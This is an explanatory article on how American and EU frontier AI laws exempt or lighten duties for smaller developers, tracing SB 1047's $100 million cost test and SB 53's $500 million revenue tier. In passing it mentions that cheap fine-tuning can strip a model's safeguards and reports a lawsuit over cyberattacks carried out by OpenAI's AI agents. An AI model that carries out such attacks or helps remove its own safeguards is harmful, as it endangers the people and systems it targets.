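# Size carve-outs for smaller developers in frontier AI law

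## What a size carve-out is and where the line can be drawn

A size carve-out is a rule that exempts developers below a stated size from some or all of a law's duties. In AI policy, such rules appear mainly in laws on frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California enacted the first American frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers the same models along with much else, and the U.S. federal proposals of 2026 add further versions. Nearly all of these laws and proposals are more lenient toward smaller developers, but they define "small" differently.

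Supporters of a carve-out want to protect challengers, meaning smaller developers trying to compete with the leading AI companies. Critics expect it to leave risky developers uncovered. The same carve-out can do both, and its effects depend a good deal on how it measures size.

The effect of a carve-out also depends on which duties a small developer escapes. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), sets out the core duties that the three state laws share. Developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. The carve-outs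 limit some of these duties to larger developers. Nearly all the frameworks that the think tank CSIS compared in *Toward a Federal Framework* also require security measures, such as protecting the model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run the model. Most of these duties require developers to plan and disclose. The advocacy group ARI complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

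### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output, and each adjustment takes multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP.

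A formula gives some feel for the number. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate assumes an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, training at 15 to 35 percent of that peak, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent of peak, a run of exactly 10^26 operations needs about 112 million chip-hours, or nearly seven weeks on 100,000 chips. The run would cost roughly $120 million under the most favourable assumptions and $560 million under the least favourable.

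Few developers publish their training compute, so the best public evidence comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its list of the largest models, which stops in mid-2025, has two above the line. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, an estimate it labels high-precision, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. The probable range for Claude Opus 4 is 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, so it may fall below the line. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below the line, at 6.4 × 10^25. GPT-5 likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If both estimates hold, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, was not legally a frontier model.

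Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released seven months before the governor signed SB 53, was above the threshold, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was at about a fifth of it. These estimates contradict Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after the signing, which states that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The first claim is also hard to reconcile with Brookings' own count of five to eight companies covered by the law, because a company must have trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, to be a large frontier developer.

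There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026, whose developers publish neither their weights nor their training details. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by capability but gives no compute figures for them. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading models of 2026 very probably exceed 10^26. However, this inference relies on a trend from which GPT-5 has already departed once.

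Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. As chips improve and budgets grow, developers further behind the leaders will cross a fixed compute threshold. This has led to interest in a second test, based on the size of the company or the cost of training.

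### Four things a law can measure

Compute is a useful measure because a developer knows before a large training run roughly how many operations it will take. SB 53 can therefore apply to anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators adopted it because, for several years, capability grew fairly predictably with compute, and large amounts of compute required scarce chips and energy that governments could track.

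The link between compute and capability has since loosened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model released in September 2024 that performs better when it has more time to reason before answering. That computing happens after training, so a count of training operations does not include it. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below 10^26 operations. Conversely, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

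Deciding which computing to count is not straightforward either. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, training that crashed and had to be restarted, or experimental techniques that yielded nothing. SB 53 settles one such question by including later fine-tuning and modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Where questions remain open, developers near the threshold have a reason to choose the lower count.

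Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much compute was used to train a model. When a company discloses the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the training run, Epoch AI calculates the compute from those figures. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's test scores. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as o1. Even the entries marked "confident" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of three. That is accurate enough for studying trends, but not for deciding whether a particular model is 10 percent over a legal limit.

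Training cost is compute multiplied by a price, so a threshold based on it has the difficulties of both. But because computing gets cheaper, a dollar test lets models that were once at the frontier drop out of the law as they become easy to train, and lawmakers added one to SB 1047 for that reason. A developer knows its budget before the run but learns the actual cost only afterwards, and that cost depends on the accounting method. Epoch AI priced Grok 4 in two ways, once at the market rent for 246 million chip-hours and once from the wear on purchased chips plus electricity. Both gave $490 million, but their agreement is limited support for the figure because both start from the same estimate of the resources used, which rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

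A test based on the cost of a training run also doesn't measure a company's total spending on AI. Before the run that produces a released model, developers pay for many experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to final training runs. They put the share at about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

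A spending test counts a developer's total spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This tracks the scale of the whole effort, whichever technique is driving progress, and they argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. A developer can tell from its own budget whether it is covered, but outsiders mostly can't. MiniMax's $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million in spending on research computing became public only because the two companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but these include the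 computing used to serve customers, and they cover no smaller firms. A regulator would need the power to request developers' financial records, and a definition that separates research from ordinary product work.

Revenue is the simplest of the four to state and has the weakest connection with danger. It measures sales, which roughly indicate how easily a company can pay for compliance. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer can be certain of its position once it has closed its accounts, but one whose sales surge in February keeps its lighter duties until the following January. Listed companies publish audited figures. Private ones usually don't have to, though a regulator could demand them. The laws also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control with the developer, so that a large group can't avoid the full duties by placing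 its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. A spending test needs the same safeguard, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier.

### What happens below the line

After choosing how to measure size, a legislature still has to decide which duties apply to developers below the threshold. The bluntest option is to exempt them entirely. SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cost too little to train, however capable it was.

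A lighter tier applies the law to smaller developers but gives them fewer duties. SB 53 does this for companies that have trained a frontier model but earn less than $500 million a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that such a company must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report on each frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish summaries of its risk assessments. A developer whose training compute has never approached 10^26 operations has neither set of duties, so SB 53 combines two carve-outs, a full exemption based on compute and a lighter tier based on revenue.

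The third design gives every developer the same duty but scales the burden to the size of the firm, through simpler procedures, shorter documents or lower fines. The EU AI Act comes closest to this in its rules for the most capable models.

The design of a carve-out affects how companies behave near the threshold. A cliff effect arises when duties rise so sharply at a threshold that a company gains by staying just below it. Brookings reports a worry that developers will keep training runs under 10^26 or structure their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A full exemption creates the largest cliff, and scaled duties create the smallest. The design also affects whether the government learns of accidents at small laboratories. A lighter tier can require incident reports, whereas a full exemption leaves the government relying on voluntary ones. SB 53, for example, encourages reports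 about models below the compute threshold but does not require them.

### The case for sparing small developers, and the case against

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers and specialists to write a safety framework, and an auditor to conduct an audit, whether it earns $50 million or $50 billion. The same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's money and of its few senior people's time. If the burden keeps challengers out, the law strengthens the companies whose power it was meant to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the regulator has few technically competent staff and should not spread them over dozens of minor developers. They also argue that the largest developers create risks of their own, because a fault in a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses use can do great damage even if the model has no unusual capacity for harm.

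The argument against a carve-out is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon meets that definition whoever built it. A small developer may well have weaker security and fewer people to test the model, and it could not pay for a disaster. On this view, the carve-out removes scrutiny where it might find the most problems. California's legislators partly conceded the point. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 itself addresses possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends that later laws not rely on computing power alone.

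How much the two arguments conflict depends on which companies the carve-out spares. A company above 10^26 operations and below $500 million in revenue is small only by this industry's standards, since by the arithmetic above it has spent roughly $120 million or more on a single training run. The fixed-cost argument is weaker for that company than for a start-up with twenty employees, which the compute line already spares. The danger argument holds only if dangerous models come from developers outside the leading group. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat that as a real possibility and admit that they have no very good answer to how the law should then deal with models behind the frontier.

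## California's SB 1047 and the $100 million training-cost trigger

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, the last of which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill went further than later state laws. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and have a way to shut it down. Later it would have had to test the model, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold back the release if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These duties fell only on the developer of a "covered model", which is why much of the argument over the bill was about the definition of that term.

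### From "or" to "and"

Wiener's first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models likely to perform about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The draft of 16 April, which became the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), fixed that comparison to 2024. It covered models trained with enough computing to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved that year. Developers get more ability out of the same computing each year, so models would have needed fewer and fewer operations to meet that standard. Over time, the law would have covered more developers, including smaller ones.

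Under the April draft, small developers could claim a "limited duty exemption" based on what a model could do, with no reference to money. A developer qualified if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, for instance because the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that plainly lacked them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to make this judgement before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also found this confusing, and its June amendments removed the exemption.

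On 20 May, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that people had raised good-faith concerns about burdens on smaller developers and academic researchers, and that he was considering a new definition of the models the bill would cover. The letter mentioned $100 million only as the cost of the largest models at the time. At a town hall soon afterwards, he announced that the figure would become a legal condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The draft of 5 June dropped the performance test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

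It is harder to establish who asked for the dollar figure. The bill's opponents included the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance, a coalition backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In a letter of 1 July to a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener wrote that he had added the $100 million condition to avoid covering start-ups by accident and to keep the bill focused on the largest and most powerful models. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal. The change therefore looks like a response to general pressure from start-ups, academics and their investors, and nothing in Wiener's letters suggests that any one company drafted it.

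The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the earlier version, blamed the change on industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he argued that replacing "or" with "and" meant the law would grow weaker over time instead of stricter. The immediate effect was small, because the two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million were roughly the same, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in July 2024. But from June onwards, every fall in the price of computing would have narrowed the bill's coverage.

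### How the cost test would have worked

The final text, which the California Legislature passed in late August, based training cost on the average market price of cloud compute, not on what the developer had actually paid. That price is the going rate for renting chips in someone else's data centre, and it applied even to companies that owned their chips or had a discount from a cloud partner. A developer therefore could not evade the law by having a sister company supply computing cheaply. It also meant that Wiener's summary, that a developer "must spend" $100 million, was slightly inaccurate. The test counted only computing, so salaries and data made no difference.

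Training cost was based on the price of computing power at the start of training. A developer could therefore work out before the run, when its first duties began, whether the bill covered its model, and a covered model would stay covered if prices later fell. But a competitor that repeated the same run two years later, at lower prices, might have no duties under the bill.

Developers had to make a reasonable assessment of their own training costs. The definition did not specify a chip, cloud provider or contract length, all of which affect the price of renting compute. A developer whose run cost $300 million could not have reasonably assessed it at under $100 million. One whose run cost $105 million could probably have justified an average price that put the cost at $95 million, and the attorney general, who enforced the bill, would have had to persuade a court that the choice was unreasonable.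 Maximum fines for the most serious violations were also based on market prices, at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Cheaper computing would therefore have reduced both the fines and the bill's coverage.

From January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached about $116 million after five years. Lawmakers often index dollar amounts so that inflation doesn't gradually tighten a rule. But the computing power used for training was getting cheaper while consumer prices rose, so indexing would have further increased how much of it a developer could buy before reaching the threshold.

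California's Government Operations Agency would have set new compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds. The Assembly committee noted that if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models trained with that much compute proved dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

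The $100 million training-cost threshold meant that the agency could have extended the bill to hardly any more developers of newly trained models. If it had found that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous, a possibility the committee took seriously, it could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. But a training run of that size costs about $14 million, so it would still have fallen short of the cost threshold. The agency could, however, have exempted more developers whenever it liked by raising the compute threshold.

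### What 10^26 operations cost

Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, close to the speed of the Nvidia chip in Denain and Wu's estimates, and suppose that a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak. Then:

operations per chip-hour = 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $139 million, and SB 1047 would have covered it.

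Now suppose the developer stores the numbers in its calculations with 8 bits each instead of 16. They are less precise, but many chips can process them twice as fast. If the run still achieves 40 percent of the higher peak, it needs 35 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. The bill counted operations regardless of their precision, so the run's size under the compute test doesn't change. But the run now costs less than $100 million, so the developer has no duties, even though the resulting model might be just as capable.

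Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the compute figure no longer matters, and the effective threshold is the amount of computing $100 million buys. The table applies the same arithmetic to three rental prices, each at 40 percent of peak.

| Price per chip-hour | Peak operations per second | Cost of 10^26 operations | Size above which the bill covers a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10^15 | $208 million | 10^26 |
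| $3 | 2 × 10^15 | $104 million | 10^26 |
| $2 | 10^15 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $2 | 2 × 10^15 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $1 | 10^15 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $1 | 2 × 10^15 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

With 16-bit numbers, the run in the example costs more than $100 million at every rent in the range Denain and Wu assumed in 2026, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With 8-bit numbers it costs between $52 million and $104 million, so the bill would have covered it only at rents near the top of that range. Denain and Wu also assumed a utilisation below 40 percent, which makes the run more expensive. Oddly, a developer that wastes chip time is more likely to be covered, because it pays more for the same number of operations, than a more skilful developer who may well build the better model.

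Estimates from the time already put the cost of 10^26 operations near $100 million. Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on an older type of chip. Mowshowitz expected the cost to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a cost of $98 million per 10^26 operations. They are too rough to show whether the cost was above or below $100 million in 2025, but they suggest that the compute and cost tests still roughly coincided.

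Mowshowitz was irritated by the drift but thought it might not matter very much, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run, and a model that fell below the threshold would usually be weaker than others the bill already covered. This is reassuring if danger comes only from the most capable model of the day, but less so if it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A cost threshold that keeps rising will eventually pass any such level.

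### The separate test for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Many developers do it because it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Legislators drafting the bill had to decide when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes responsible for the result.

Under the June draft, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute no longer counted as a derivative of the original. To apply this rule, the fine-tuner had to know how much compute the original developer had used, so the draft required developers to pass on enough information for others to work it out. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. In August Wiener added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety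 Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this was meant to protect open-source developers. He pointed out that no agency could change the $10 million figure and that nobody would take on duties because of someone else's earlier fine-tuning.

The operation count would have decided most cases. In the example above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million with 16-bit numbers and $21 million with 8-bit ones, both well over $10 million. The dollar condition would matter only if 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million or if the agency lowered the compute threshold. Here, unlike with newly trained models, the agency had considerable room to extend the law by lowering that threshold. At $139 million per 10^26 operations, it could have gone down to about 7 × 10^24 before the $10 million floor made further reductions ineffective.

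The committee was more concerned about fine-tuning than about the threshold's exact position. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the GPT-4 total. Someone could therefore undo a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing that would make them its legal developer, and the original developer would remain responsible for preventing this. The committee doubted that the original developer could prevent it. The August amendments eased the burden by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and by excluding harms that the model did not materially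 help to cause.

The final text may also have opened a gap by accident. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost exceeding $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it qualified in some other way, such as by being combined with other software. Nothing in Calvin's summary suggests that Wiener intended this, and it was probably a drafting mistake. The gap would have mattered because someone stripping the safeguards from an open model would do it through cheap fine-tuning.

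### Start-ups, open models and the sponsors' replies

The new definition did not end the opposition. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun all opposed the bill. Opponents argued that its language was vague and that it would concentrate power in a few rich companies and hold back start-ups and open-source developers. Y Combinator called the compute threshold arbitrary because the technology was changing and the number of operations might not track the risks of future models.

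Wiener had a good reply about start-ups' own models. The bill placed no developer's duties on a company that spent less than $100 million on computing to train a model from scratch, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model. No agency could change either dollar amount. He added that developers of any size could already be sued for negligence if their models caused harm. He conceded part of Y Combinator's point about the threshold, writing that it was meant to exclude models that tests had shown to be harmless and that the state could revise the compute figure as knowledge improved.

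The objection about open models was harder to answer because a size carve-out does not address it. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that many small start-ups build their products on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. If SB 1047 made Meta reluctant to release its next model openly, those start-ups would lose a source of models they depended on, even though the bill placed no duty on them. The AI Alliance warned that start-ups would rely more on proprietary systems as a result. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

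A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) in June said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near what was then the frontier. This concern was reasonable for the spring drafts, which set a fixed performance standard that more models would have met each year. It applies poorly to the later drafts, because their cost test would have exempted models that met that standard as they became cheaper to train.

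Wiener replied that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control, so it ended when the developer released the weights. He had also reserved a seat on the board for the open-source community. Both points were correct, but neither resolved the main difficulty. The bill still prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause a critical harm. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later add safeguards or withdraw the model, as it could if it offered the model only through its own website, so it would have needed to be more confident that the model was safe before release. Mowshowitz thought this was right, because safeguards on an open model are trivial to remove and the developer knows it. No one can know whether Meta or any other developer would have stopped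 releasing open models. The bill could still have hurt challengers without regulating them, and no choice of threshold for start-ups' own models would have prevented that.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for covering both too little and too much. Because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

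The reply from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mocked the veto message's complaint that the bill went both too far and not far enough. The two objections are compatible, because any size threshold can include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

Newsom's claim about small models was a prediction, and he gave no example. It was not an obvious prediction in 2024. Wiener maintained that even the most powerful models of the time lacked the capabilities the bill was aimed at, and the Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. If they were right, smaller general-purpose models posed little catastrophic risk yet. The prediction was more plausible for later years, partly for a reason Newsom did not mention. Because the bill used a cost test, it would have exempted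 larger and larger training runs as prices fell.

Even if the prediction was right, it was a better argument for widening the bill than for vetoing it. Missing some dangerous models does not make a law worse than no law unless people relax because of it, and Newsom offered no evidence that they would. Until June, the bill had included at least part of the wider test he seemed to want. Wiener removed that part, the performance clause, to satisfy people who thought the bill covered too many developers. Restoring it would have caught general-purpose models that matched the 2024 frontier with less computing, but not the specialised models Newsom mentioned. This is because the April draft measured performance on general benchmarks, and a small model built only for biology could do poorly on those and still be dangerous.

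The veto message's alternative, regulating systems according to where they are used, works when a company has chosen the setting and can answer for it, as with a model that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid. But when a person uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan an attack, there is no high-risk deployment that a regulator could check beforehand. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, said at Wiener's town hall that making such an attack illegal will not stop a terrorist organisation from attempting it. For this type of risk, somebody has to examine models before release, so the law needs a way to choose which ones.

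Newsom had a stronger argument when he asked for a threshold that follows evidence about risk. SB 1047 required an agency to keep the compute threshold up to date, but it also set a fixed training-cost threshold that made most possible updates useless. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and replaced training cost with revenue.

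## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue tier

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They must disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard for their safety work and gives the state no power to stop a release. Wiener, who wrote both bills, no longer used training cost to measure a developer's size. He settled on revenue in July 2025, then changed both the revenue threshold and its effect in September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

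### From $100 million to $500 million

The draft that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July had no revenue test. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Wiener then agreed to cover only companies that also had gross revenue above $100 million a year. The committee explained in its analysis that this would avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups. It took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

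The committee also relied on the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto. The Working Group's report said that training compute might work best as a low-cost first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. The committee accepted that compute alone was not enough and added a revenue test. The report is an odd basis for that test, because it advised against thresholds based on general features of a company.

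In July the bill placed every duty on "large developers", so a company below the $100 million revenue line would have been fully exempt even if it trained a frontier model. Amendments dated 5 September raised the line to $500 million and divided developers into two tiers. All frontier developers would have a few basic duties, and those above the line would also have the rest. The change greatly reduced the proposed duties for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and slightly increased them for companies below $100 million.

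The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the amendments were meant to address opposition concerns. The amendments removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. They also stopped applying the bill's duties to a covered company's smaller general-purpose models, which the July text had included.

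The amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Under the July draft, starting in 2027, the Attorney General could have changed the compute threshold or added tests based on capability or money without a new law. Only the legislature could extend coverage to "less well-resourced" developers or those well behind the frontier. But if the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required the Attorney General to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a response. The final law has no such requirement. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions instead, and it can only make recommendations.

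### What each tier has to do

The table gives the main duties in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
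| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, review it yearly, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Send summaries of assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
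| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | No such statement about compliance with the framework |
| Employees who raise concerns | No retaliation or gagging, and regular notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

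Summaries of the law sometimes misstate which tier a duty applies to. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for example, lists internal reporting mechanisms among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only of large ones.

A smaller developer's model report contains little that wouldn't already be on its product page. The company need not disclose whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, or what it found. It may not lie about such risks, but it is allowed to publish nothing about them.

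Incident reporting is more useful, though the definition of an incident is narrow. The July draft counted any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, but under the final version, theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a small laboratory's best model, the laboratory would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Large developers have the same reporting duty, but they must also describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights.

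SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At a large company this could be a whole department, but a small laboratory with no duty to write a safety framework may have nobody in such a job. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their employer is breaking a statute. SB 53 is broader in one respect, because the employees it covers can also report catastrophic risks from their employer's models below the compute threshold.

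The biggest duty that smaller developers escape is publishing and following a framework. The framework's value to the public depends on how seriously a company takes it, because a large developer must explain its approach to a list of topics but decides for itself what risk is acceptable. Once it has published the framework, however, it can be fined for not following it. The revenue tier therefore spares smaller companies from making a safety promise that the state can enforce.

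### A penalty clause that names only large developers

Section 22757.15 allows the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty from "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. Smaller developers also have the first three duties, although they have fewer documents to publish, but the penalty does not apply to them. A developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law but cannot be fined under SB 53.

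The summary printed at the head of the bill mentions a civil penalty for noncompliance without limiting it to large developers. The committee's September analysis describes the penalty correctly but gives no reason for the limit. Legislators may have wanted to go easy on smaller companies, or the limit may be left over from an earlier draft. Until September the bill had only one tier, so a penalty on large developers covered every developer with duties under the bill. Amendments added the second tier only six days before the committee's hearing, and nobody may have noticed that the penalty clause no longer covered all of those developers.

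Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation for protected reporting can sue a frontier developer of any size, ask for a quick court order and recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that the reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But no private person can sue under SB 53 over a missing model report or an unreported incident.

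California's Unfair Competition Law probably fills part of the gap. It lets the Attorney General sue over any unlawful business practice, which courts generally interpret to include breaches of other statutes. The Attorney General could ask a judge to order a small developer to publish its report or disclose an incident, and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The order would matter much more than the penalties to a company that can afford a frontier training run.

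SB 53 seems to leave this route open, since section 5(c) preserves existing rights and remedies. A developer could reply that legislators exempted smaller companies from penalties on purpose. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That case is unlikely to settle the question because OpenAI is a large developer.

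If no other law applies, whether the smaller developers meet their duties depends mainly on their willingness to comply. They can still face ordinary negligence claims if a model hurts someone, and a failure to report might count against them in court, but by then it is too late to act on an early warning.

### Affiliates and the preceding year

SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates when determining whether the developer is large. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if a retailer with $3 billion in sales owns it. If one investor controls both a laboratory and a hotel chain, the hotels' revenue counts toward the laboratory's total.

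An investor's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold only if the investor controls the developer. A cloud company could invest billions of dollars in a developer for a minority stake without control, and none of the cloud company's revenue would be added to the developer's. SB 53 does not set a percentage at which a stake becomes control, so lawyers could dispute whether an investor with 40 percent of the votes and a veto over major decisions has it.

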